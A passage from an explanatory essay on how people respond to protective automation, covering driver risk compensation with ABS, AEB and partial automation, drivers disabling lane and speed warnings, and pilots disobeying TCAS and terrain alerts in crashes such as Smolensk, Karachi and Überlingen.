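Some of the extra accidents may have a purely physical cause. Even if its driver behaves exactly as before, a car that stops sooner is more likely to be hit from behind by one that can't. According to Wilde, the ABS cabs were over-represented in accidents that were not their drivers' fault. An analysis of crashes in five US states found a similar pattern on wet roads, where ABS reduced a car's risk of hitting the vehicle ahead by about 32% but raised its risk of being hit from behind by about 30%.

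The national figures were disappointing too. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a rise in single-vehicle crashes almost completely cancelled the safety advantage of cars with ABS. Some researchers suspected that people were driving faster. Another possibility is that panicking drivers steered off the road because ABS let them steer while braking hard. Crash totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

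### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) gives drivers very little to respond to, because it does nothing on almost every journey and many owners have never felt it work. Still, crashes have fallen a great deal, which suggests that drivers don't always cancel out added safety by watching less or taking more risk.

The estimates based on the most data come from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS matched the equipment lists of 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. For each system, it counted the crashes that the system should prevent among cars with and without it. To allow for differences in how much people drive, it divided each group's count by the number of times cars in that group were hit from behind, which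 should depend mostly on time spent in traffic.

| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% fewer | 55% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% fewer (injury crashes only) | 8% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
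| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5% fewer | 9% fewer | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4% fewer | 11% fewer | 12% fewer |

These are net figures, so the 49% already accounts for any extra crashes caused by drivers with AEB following more closely. AEB has also improved, with the reduction in crashes rising from 46% in cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% in those of 2021–2023. A study of General Motors vehicles, summarised in CollisionWeek's *GM UMTRI study finds advanced driver assistance features cut injury crashes* (2026), found 57% fewer injury crashes with AEB and 14% fewer with lane keeping.

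The PARTS method assumes that AEB does not affect how often a car is hit from behind. This is a weakness, because ABS apparently did affect it. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked the assumption with mileage records. Cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead about 0.09 times per million miles, and cars without it about 0.22 times. After adjustment for model year, state and other differences, the reduction was 50%, almost the same as the other method's estimate. Cars with AEB were also hit from behind about 6% less often. A more cautious calculation could not exclude a small increase, but it did exclude anything close to the 30% increase found for ABS on wet roads.

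Drivers might still compensate for AEB in ways that lead to crashes it does not address, for instance by speeding more because they feel protected. Research on other safety equipment is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* describes one study in which wearing a helmet made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men rode significantly faster with one but women did not. Even if drivers of cars with safety systems did speed more, the systems would not necessarily be the cause, since people who like to drive fast may also buy better-equipped cars.

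### Cars that drive while the driver supervises

Partial automation combines lane centring, which steers, with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the system fails. Like an autopilot, it does the operator's ordinary work, so it is not protective automation, though many buyers think of it as a safety feature. It relies on automatic emergency braking and other protective systems to cover some of its failures.

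The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared BMW and Nissan vehicles with different sets of equipment and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). According to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without, and adding adaptive cruise control brought the reduction to 54%. For BMWs, property damage claims fell by 25% with a package that included adaptive cruise control, and by nearly the same amount when the package also had lane centring.

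Crash rates were lower still in vehicles with partial automation, but Jessica Cicchino of IIHS did not credit the system. *IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes* explains that the apparent benefit was just as large on low-speed roads, where drivers have little use for it. Something else about those vehicles or their owners was probably responsible. The study was limited because the police reports didn't record whether the system was on. The vehicles were also 5 to 11 years old, so newer systems may do better.

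Finding no benefit is different from finding harm. If the system steers more steadily than a person but the person watches less, the two effects could roughly cancel, leaving crash rates almost unchanged. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, which have no human supervisor, had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four US cities. These cars have far more sensors than a Nissan Rogue and work in mapped areas, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of supervision. The result still suggests that automated driving can prevent crashes when safety doesn't depend on someone staying alert with nothing to do.

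Studies of drivers' attention support that reading. In 2021, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 20 volunteers who had each driven an unfamiliar car for a month. Ten had a Volvo with partial automation, and ten had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. The Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers is a small sample, but the change happened within the same people as they got used to the system, so a difference between buyers can't explain it.

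In 2022, IIHS also surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which made a car self-driving. Even so, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. The gap between brands suggests that design and marketing affect what drivers believe, though the brands also attract different kinds of buyers.

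The usual remedy is to remind drivers to pay attention. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The drivers learned to silence the warnings while continuing with other activities. They typically nudged the steering wheel within about three seconds, which is excellent compliance with an alarm but shows only that the driver has a hand free.

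### The Tesla and Ford crashes

NHTSA's main investigation of Autopilot, which closed in April 2024, examined 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and described a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had recalled more than two million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. Because crashes had continued, NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

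NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It examines two night-time crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. In San Antonio, a Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. In both cases, the driver of the vehicle ahead had just swerved around the obstruction.

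The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash mainly to distraction caused by over-reliance on the automation. The driver was probably distracted by the navigation screen. In Philadelphia the driver had been drinking, had possibly used cannabis, and was probably using her phone. The board blamed that crash on impairment, speed, and distraction caused by over-reliance. It is hard to say how much over-reliance contributed there, because driving drunk while looking at a phone is dangerous with or without automation.

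The car's monitoring system could miss inattention. A camera watched the driver's eyes and triggered an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, in which time a car at 75 mph travels about 550 feet. Any brief glance forward restarted the count, so a driver could look away for four and a half seconds, glance up for half a second and repeat this indefinitely, spending 90% of the time not watching the road. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

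The drivers were also less protected than they probably thought. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford chose this limit because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars at long range, and braking unnecessarily on a highway is dangerous. The owner's manual does not mention the limit. AEB was supposed to brake in these cases, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect AEB of that generation to recognise a stationary car at high speed at night. Both systems were therefore weak in the same conditions, so avoiding a crash depended on the driver, even though the automation had taken over most of the driver's work.

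Ford noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. That is accurate, and the cars behaved as designed, but the board mostly criticized the design. Two crashes can't show whether BlueCruise makes driving more or less dangerous on average, and no public data on miles driven with the system on would settle the question.

### What drivers switch off

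Drivers who over-trust partial automation may still turn off a lane warning in the same car. Reagan and colleagues (2018) inspected vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of them, but lane departure warning or lane keeping was on in only 51%.

The simplest explanation is that lane systems interrupt drivers more often than AEB does. AEB acts when a crash is imminent. A lane system responds whenever a wheel approaches a line and the turn signal is off, and drivers cross lines on purpose to pass a cyclist, avoid a pothole or cut slightly across a bend. Most of these alerts are nuisance alerts in the strict sense, because the equipment is working and the driver already knows the car is crossing the line. Fighter pilots accepted Auto GCAS for much the same reason that drivers leave AEB on.

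The form of the alert also affects whether drivers leave it on. Flannagan and colleagues (2016) collected data by radio link from General Motors cars, some of which warned drivers with beeps and some with a vibrating seat. Drivers had the lane warning off 71% of the time when it beeped and 38% of the time when it vibrated. The two versions were equally likely to be wrong, but a beep lets everyone in the car know about the driver's supposed mistake. More recently, CollisionWeek carried an IIHS report that fewer drivers are turning off their lane departure systems, which suggests that carmakers have made them less annoying.

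When drivers switch these systems off, crash statistics understate how well the systems work. The PARTS data show which systems each car was built with, but not whether they were switched on. If half of drivers turn lane keeping off, and they are otherwise like the drivers who leave it on, a 5% average reduction in crashes means a reduction of about 10% for people who use it. The true figure could be higher or lower, since people who switch the system off may be the ones who most need it.

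Speed assistance reads the speed limit from signs and maps, then warns a speeding driver or makes it harder to accelerate. New cars in the European Union must have it, though drivers may override it or switch it off for the journey. In British trials of a version that drivers could override, Lai and Carsten (2012) found that it was overridden most on the roads where it was most needed and by the drivers whose safety it would have improved most.

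Wrong readings explain some of this. A car gives a false alarm when it picks up the speed limit from a side road and warns a driver doing 60 mph on a highway. But a driver who is speeding deliberately may find a correct warning just as unwelcome, and better sensors won't change that.

Carmakers can also design systems that let drivers weaken or turn off protection. Ford's system let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit. The usual limit at the Philadelphia site was 55 mph, so drivers could have set 75 mph there if the system had missed the lower work-zone limit. Nobody knows whether the driver had this feature on, because the car did not record that. Drivers could also turn off AEB and keep using BlueCruise.

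### When protection changes behaviour, and whose

People can only respond to protection they notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which invite people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't. James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, likewise argued that people will not compensate for a measure they don't know is there. Noticing has to mean more than knowing that a feature exists. Owners know that their cars have AEB but get no daily reminder of it, whereas a driver with lane centring feels the wheel turn by itself for the whole journey.

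Lane centring's constant steering also removes a task that held the driver's attention. A driver steering by hand must look at the road every few seconds or drift out of the lane. With lane centring, she can look away and nothing happens, and over-reliance grew in the same way in the complacency experiments. With AEB, the driver still does all of the driving, so it doesn't free any attention for a phone.

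Drivers also need a reward for taking more risk. A taxi driver who hurries can fit in another fare, and in Munich the company at first paid for the damage. Wilde reports that accidents fell in cabs both with and without ABS after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs. In an encyclopaedia article, he describes a German scheme that paid professional truck and van drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an at-fault accident. Accident costs fell to less than a third within a year and stayed there for over three decades. These results support his view that incentives matter, but not his stronger claim that technical protection is useless without them, since AEB halved rear-end crashes without any bonus for drivers.

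The taxi and truck drivers were professionals, so driving for a living evidently doesn't prevent risk compensation. Airline crews with TAWS seem unlikely to compensate much, because they gain nothing by flying closer to a ridge, and the airline sets their routes and can check their recorded flight data. Compensation is more plausible for fighter pilots, who gain a tactical advantage from flying low. The test pilot who flew lower "more comfortably" with Auto GCAS is a small piece of evidence for it. Commercial pilots in Alaska also gain from taking risks, because flying in worse weather lets them complete more trips.

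Reduced monitoring probably carries over to professionals more fully, since trained pilots in simulators missed unannounced failures much as students did. But an airliner's crew in cruise usually has minutes to notice that the autopilot has stopped holding altitude, while a driver at highway speed may reach a stopped vehicle within five seconds. The same lapse should therefore cause fewer crashes in cruise than on a highway, though near the ground a flight crew may have little more time than a driver.

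## How often crews disobey terrain and collision warnings, and what it costs

Airline crews don't follow many of the collision-avoidance instructions they receive, and almost none of those flights end in a collision. Accident reports give a different impression because investigators mostly study flights on which a crew ignored a warning and people died. To measure the harm disobedience does, we have to count all the warnings, including those that weren't followed by an accident.

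### Resolution advisories over Europe

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder sends the details to the ground, so they could compare each instruction with what the aircraft then did. They found 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year receives one about every ten years, so few European pilots can have heard enough useless advisories in flight to become numb to them.

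They first applied a strict test of whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory began. Only 38% had, while 34% were moving in the opposite direction. The 34% figure spread widely. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' federations, reported that 34% "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction".

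Most of the pilots counted as moving in the wrong direction probably had not done so. About two thirds of the advisories told the crew to level off, typically when the aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude. TCAS is designed for a pilot who takes five seconds to react and then changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet a minute every second. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet a minute who does this is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds, so the strict test could count a correct response as a move in the wrong direction.

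Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method, which allows for reaction time and for the aircraft's speed at the start. It gives quite different results:

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method, all advisories | Second method, all advisories | Second method, "climb" only | Second method, "descend" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 30% | 34% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 41% | 35% |
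| None | Not separated | 9% | 24% | 23% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The second method is fairer, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add it in 2025 to the system its member airlines use to compare flight data. Even by this method, crews properly followed instructions to climb or descend only about a third of the time. Slowness does not explain the crews who did nothing. Of the 35 who had not responded to a "climb" after eight seconds, none had started climbing by twelve seconds. By then the conflict was over for 13 of them, 20 had still done nothing, and two were moving the wrong way.

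Pilots often say that crews ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft. That is most plausible at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, but European crews also failed to follow many advisories at high altitude. The study did not examine crews' reasons. By the second method, airline crews followed 59% of advisories, compared with 40% for business-jet crews.

Some crews could not have received a TCAS resolution advisory. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS was not operating on 1.4% and was set to give only traffic advisories on another 0.6%. Michalski and Drozdowski thought most crews in the second group had chosen that setting by mistake.

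### Resolution advisories in the United States

An American study covered far more advisories but defined obedience more loosely. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) examined 80,955 encounters near large US airports in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. These advisories call for 1,500 feet a minute, but the study counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By that measure, 56% of pilots responded.

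This is not directly comparable with the European figures. Compliance rates depend heavily on whether a slow or gentle climb counts as a response. In Europe, including these weak responses raises the share of crews who responded to a "climb" instruction from 30% to 71%.

The US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012) reported that crews complied with 65% to 70% of the US collision advisories that required a manoeuvre. Some of the non-compliance was within US rules, which the NBAA pointed out differ from the international standard. The FAA excuses pilots who have definitely seen the other aircraft, while the international standard excuses them only if obeying would endanger their own.

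Much of the disobedience was also harmless. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Olszta and Olson examined 36,689 advisories around five airports, partly because aviation organisations had complained of such alerts. Crews landing on parallel runways had an especially good reason to disobey, since they can often see the aircraft beside them and would have to abandon the landing to obey a "climb". Only 7% of crews on parallel approaches responded when an advisory told them to reverse vertical direction, which nearly always meant to stop descending and climb.

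Experienced nurses seem to ignore useless alarms and obey important ones, but Londner and Moss's simulations suggest that pilots do not do the same with collision advisories. The researchers simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters, first giving every crew told to "climb" or "descend" the same average chance of responding, and then varying that chance with the circumstances as the radar data suggested. The collision risk was higher in the second version, because crews were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response would have helped most.

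That result is somewhat uncertain, because the response rates came from mostly safe encounters near airports, and a pilot about to collide may see the other aircraft and behave differently. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that disobeying warnings will be harmless in an emergency just because it is harmless in ordinary traffic.

### Terrain warnings

The best data on how crews respond to terrain warnings come from EGPWS, Honeywell's version of TAWS, which stores flight data from 20 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) presents Honeywell's analysis of records from more than 18 million flights up to mid-2012. Honeywell measured response time as the time until the aircraft's nose had risen by more than 1.4 degrees. It published how quickly crews responded when they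 did, but IATA's document omits the most important figure, which is how many didn't respond at all.

Among crews that responded, the most common response time was two seconds, according to Darby (2012) in *À la Mode*. Honeywell's Yasuo Ishihara found little difference in how quickly or how often crews reacted to "pull up" and to milder alerts, though he had expected a faster and more frequent response to "pull up". He also warned that the units did not record the weather or the time of day. In clear daylight, standard procedures often allowed a crew to carry on, so even a full count of non-responses would include legitimate decisions as well as disobedience. It would also miss anyone who took more than ten seconds to respond.

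In the same records, a destination runway missing from the system's database set off 44% of terrain awareness alerts, often because the airline had not installed the latest version. Another 13% came from errors in the aircraft's computed position, and 12% from crews manoeuvring near terrain they could see. Only about 2% came from aircraft descending too early or actually flying towards terrain or an obstacle.

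Under the cost rule, responding is easily justified when 1 alert in 50 is real, but such a low rate also helps explain why crews doubt the warnings. An airline could prevent much of that doubt by updating a database, which would remove a large share of the false alarms.

Business aviation may have a worse problem. Richard Meikle, who leads a working group on these accidents, told NBAA (2026) that response rates to terrain alerts were "generally quite poor", by day or night and in clear weather or cloud. If he is right, good visibility can't be the main reason crews don't respond. NBAA published no figure, so "poor" could mean that crews ignore a tenth of the alerts or most of them.

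NBAA has started surveying pilots about why they respond to warnings late or not at all. Meikle suggests that some think they have more time than they do, that some don't believe the warnings, and that training seldom explains how the system decides to alert. These explanations remain guesses, because the survey was still inviting participants when Business Aviation Insider published *NBAA Safety Committee Works to Reduce Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents* in its May/June 2026 issue. The survey should help explain pilots' reasoning, but volunteers' answers are a poor way to measure how often pilots disobey warnings.

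NBAA also credits TAWS with a 98% fall in airline CFIT over two decades. Satellite navigation and better approach procedures surely contributed by keeping aircraft away from terrain. But a fall of that size would be surprising if airline crews ignored most genuine terrain warnings.

### Smolensk, 2010

On 10 April 2010, a Polish Air Force Tupolev Tu-154M crashed in fog while approaching a military airfield at Smolensk, Russia, killing all 96 people on board. It was carrying President Lech Kaczyński, senior commanders and members of parliament to a ceremony for the Polish officers whom the Soviet Union murdered at Katyn in 1940.

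The airfield was not in the database of the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS). TAWS normally gives no warning when an aircraft descends towards a runway in its database, but it treats a landing anywhere else as a flight into the ground. The crew could therefore have expected "terrain ahead" and "pull up" even on a perfect approach in clear weather. Nobody survived to explain the crew's thinking, but they probably took the warnings for the usual false alarm at an unlisted airfield.

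That belief would have been reasonable with the runway in view, but in fog the crew had only its instruments and was misreading its height. The navigator was calling out radio altimeter heights above the ground while the aircraft crossed a valley, which made it seem higher above the runway than it was. The captain's pressure altimeter was set wrongly and read about 165 metres too high. The aircraft struck trees about a kilometre short of the runway and below runway level.

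Two official inquiries reported in 2011 and disagreed about the pressure on the crew. The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates accidents in several former Soviet states, concluded that the commander of the Polish Air Force was in the cockpit, and that his presence and the president's expected displeasure at a diversion had pushed the captain to continue. The Polish state commission found no direct pressure on the crew. It gave more weight to poor training in the regiment that flew officials, and to Russian controllers who told the crew the plane was on the correct path when it wasn't. Polish forensic experts later disputed that the voice on the recording was the commander's.

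The two inquiries also differed on whether the crew meant to land. The Polish commission concluded that the crew had decided to abandon the approach but tried to do so through the autopilot, which could not perform the manoeuvre at an airfield without an instrument landing system. If so, they did eventually act, but too late and by the wrong means. A later Polish commission blamed explosions on board, but the government that took office in December 2023 disbanded that commission.

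The captain at Smolensk may not have needed an order to feel pressure to land. In August 2008, during the war in Georgia, another captain had angered President Kaczyński by refusing to fly him to Tbilisi. The Smolensk captain had been the co-pilot on that flight, so he knew the trouble a diversion might bring him. Alaskan pilots described similar pressure, without any orders, when a village was waiting for its mail.

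### Karachi, 2020

On 22 May 2020, Pakistan International Airlines flight 8303, an Airbus A320, arrived near Karachi thousands of feet too high. The approach controller told the crew to break off the approach and turn to lose height, but the captain replied that they were comfortable and continued.

The crew descended steeply and much too fast. They had lowered the landing gear early in the approach, but it came up again about five miles from the runway, for reasons nobody has firmly established. Warnings sounded for excessive speed, descent rate, terrain and landing gear. The aircraft touched down on its engines, scraped along the runway and took off again. Both damaged engines then failed, and the aircraft crashed into a residential street, killing 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground.

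These warnings were all true, so the crew's mistake was different from the one at Smolensk. The pilots already knew that they were high and fast. They may have taken all the alarms as reminders of this, which would be of no use to a crew that had decided to accept a steep approach. But the gear warning, which sounded among them, contained new information.

The pressure seems to have come mostly from the approach itself. Psychologists use the term "plan continuation" for the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions have turned against it. This tendency usually strengthens as the goal gets closer. The controller had offered an easy alternative that would have taken a few minutes.

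A month after the crash, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that the pilots had been overconfident and distracted by talk of the coronavirus. In its final report, the accident board also blamed the crew for disregarding procedures and the controller's instructions, but added that controllers had failed to tell the crew about the gear-up touchdown. It criticised the lack of clear rules about flying while fasting and the airline's weak programme for analysing recorded flight data.

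Crews normally continue an unstable approach, one that is too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing. A Flight Safety Foundation project on go-arounds found that about 3.5% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. That leaves roughly 34,000 per million approaches that crews should have abandoned but didn't, nearly all of which end in a safe landing. The Karachi crew also continued, but from a far worse starting point, and they had probably learned from earlier safe landings that continuing works.

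### Counting what nobody reports

Crews disobey warnings quite often, but the hazard itself is rare. Accident reports therefore mislead readers into thinking that disobedience is usually fatal.

The missing figures are hard to recover, because crews leave little record when they pull up in time or ignore a warning without harm. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US rules require a report to the NTSB only for resolution advisories in high-altitude airspace, or on instrument flights where obeying was necessary to avoid a substantial risk of collision. A crew that ignores an unnecessary advisory near an airport therefore usually doesn't have to report it.

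Even in radar data, selecting cases by how they turned out can make pilots seem to obey far less often than they do. Michalski and Drozdowski separately examined encounters in which the aircraft passed within a mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Of the 20 such encounters with a "climb" advisory, 17 (85%) had no response, compared with 24% of all "climb" advisories. Part of the difference arises because a crew that climbs promptly is less likely to pass that close to the other aircraft.

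Those encounters do show how failing to follow an advisory can reduce separation. On average, the aircraft passed 625 feet apart vertically when the crew followed the "climb" and 297 feet apart when it did nothing, and one pair passed with 24 feet between them. The averages are rough, though, because only two crews had followed the advisory. Another EUROCONTROL review covered 90 serious losses of separation. Seven were in the most serious class, and in two of those seven a crew had not followed an advisory. The reviewers wrote that only "Providence" had resolved those two.

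How many crashes a given rate of disobedience produces depends mostly on how many warnings are real. Suppose that two groups of crews each receive 10,000 terrain warnings and ignore 40% of them. Suppose also that obeying always works, and that half of the real hazards that crews ignore end in a crash:

| | Hazards rare (1 warning in 1,000 is real) | Hazards common (1 in 50 is real) |
|---|---|---|
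| Warnings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Warnings ignored | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Real hazards | 10 | 200 |
| Real hazards ignored | 4 | 80 |
| Crashes | 2 | 40 |

The crews in both groups behave identically, but one group crashes 20 times as often. An investigator would find an ignored warning before every crash in both groups, even if the crews obeyed 99% of their warnings. The share of crashes with an ignored warning is therefore a very poor measure of how often crews obey warnings. We also can't use the five Alaskan crashes with inhibited alerts, or the pilots saved by Auto GCAS, to estimate how often pilots respond to a warning.

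The table assumes that crews ignore real and false warnings equally often. Suppose instead that crews in the second group can recognise danger, and ignore only 20 of the 200 real warnings but 3,980 of the false ones. They then have 10 crashes instead of 40. If they are less likely to obey when the danger is real, as Londner and Moss's simulations suggest for collisions, and ignore 120 real warnings and 3,880 false ones, they have 60 crashes. The overall compliance rate is 60% in all three cases.

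On present evidence, operators' choices probably account for a large share of the few accidents in which a working system gave a timely warning, but each ignored warning causes very little harm on average. A better estimate would require knowing how often crews obey real warnings. Airlines could measure this by matching every alert on their flight recorders with the weather and the terrain, and working out what would have happened if the crew had done nothing. They would need to routinely analyse flights that ended safely, and the Karachi investigators found that Pakistan International Airlines' programme for this kind of analysis was very weak.

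## Whether operators should be able to switch off or overrule protection

A crew that ignores a warning usually comes to no harm, but in rare cases everyone on board can die. To prevent this, regulators could require operators to obey warnings, or designers could build systems that operators can't switch off. But protective equipment also fails, and when it does, the operator may be the only person able to notice.

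An operator often knows things the sensor can't detect, such as whether the ridge is in plain view. But the same operator may be disoriented, hurried or overconfident, and so may be wrong without realizing it.

### Who is right when they disagree

The power to overrule matters only when the operator and the system disagree, so the relevant figure is how often the system is right in those cases, not how reliable it is overall. Suppose a pilot and a warning system each judge correctly 99% of the time whether there is danger, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each is then right in half of their disagreements. If the system is instead right 99.9% of the time and the pilot still 99%, the system is right in about 91% of disagreements.

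The stakes matter as well, and the cost rule for alarms applies here too. Let q be the chance that the system is right in a disagreement, Lo the loss if the operator wrongly overrules it, and Ls the loss if the system wrongly gets its way. Letting the system prevail is better when:

q > Ls/(Lo + Ls)

For TCAS, Ls is usually small. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a correct response to most resolution advisories takes an aircraft no more than a few hundred feet from its cleared altitude. Obeying is therefore worthwhile even if TCAS is wrong in most disagreements, but a system that can itself crash the aircraft has to be right more than half the time to be worth obeying.

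Mistakes tend to persist. A disoriented pilot may be wrong for a minute at a time, and a broken sensor may give wrong readings for the rest of the flight. The chance q can be close to 1 on one flight and close to 0 on the next, and the pilot has to work out whether it is high or low on the current flight.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 died. Both aircraft had working TCAS units, which coordinated their instructions. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's crew also descended, because a controller in Zurich had told them to, although TCAS was instructing them to climb.

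The timeline comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau:

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory. |
| 43 seconds | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 seconds | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. Both begin to descend. |
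| 29 seconds | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 22 seconds | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message. |
| 8 seconds | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. |

Either source of instructions would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their cruising level, so if the Boeing had stayed at its assigned altitude, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, the two would have moved apart.

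TCAS differs from a terrain warning because the hazard is another aircraft, which may also be manoeuvring. A pilot who manoeuvres against TCAS can cause a fatal collision with an aircraft whose crew is obeying it. EUROCONTROL warns that manoeuvring against TCAS can create more risk than having no TCAS on board.

The Tupolev's crew had reasons for their choice. They had been watching the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute and probably expected to have to avoid it. The TCAS instruction to climb came just as the controller finished speaking and the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The co-pilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the instruction. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot asked whether they should descend, but the controller's second call ended the discussion.

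The controller didn't know what TCAS had instructed. He was working alone at two workstations, speaking on two frequencies, and occupied with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off. The maintenance had also shut down the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried eleven times to call him. In his second radio call to the Tupolev, he said the Boeing was to its right, when it was on the left.

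The BFU found the instructor's decision understandable from his point of view, but argued that a crew in that position has no better information than TCAS. That seems right, because at night the crew could see the Boeing's lights but couldn't judge its height by eye, and the controller's radar data were older than the data in TCAS.

### Conflicting guidance and an earlier near miss

In 2002, a pilot could have found support in the rules for either following an advisory or manoeuvring against it. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. ICAO had also warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in an annex devoted mainly to technical specifications.

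The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which suggests that the controller comes first. It also required pilots to follow an advisory without delay, even if it conflicted with a clearance. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it ranked watching for other aircraft and following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The BFU listed this confusion among the systemic causes.

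Almost the same thing had happened over Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, near Yaizu, a controller told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend, just as TCAS instructed it to climb and a DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022) puts the gap between the aircraft at about 130 feet, while Fullbrook (2002) reported ten metres. They carried 677 people. The last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

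The near miss counts against the view that pilots should be free to rely on their eyes. Visibility was excellent and each crew could see the other aircraft. The 747's captain saw the DC-10's vapour trail and judged that descending would resolve the conflict. The investigators concluded that pilots can't reliably judge another aircraft's motion at that speed and height until that aircraft is very close. They also calculated that if the 747 had followed its TCAS instruction, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the two aircraft passed, instead of 35,700.

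Japan's investigators wanted TCAS to take precedence over controllers, but their report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

### The rule that followed, and a dissent

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that the agency asked governments in August 2002 to stress the importance of following advisories, and amended its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

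Under the rule, a pilot may still disregard TCAS when obeying it would endanger the aircraft. According to ICAO, stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings also take priority over TCAS. A pilot who thinks he can see the other aircraft must still obey TCAS, since he may be looking at the wrong one.

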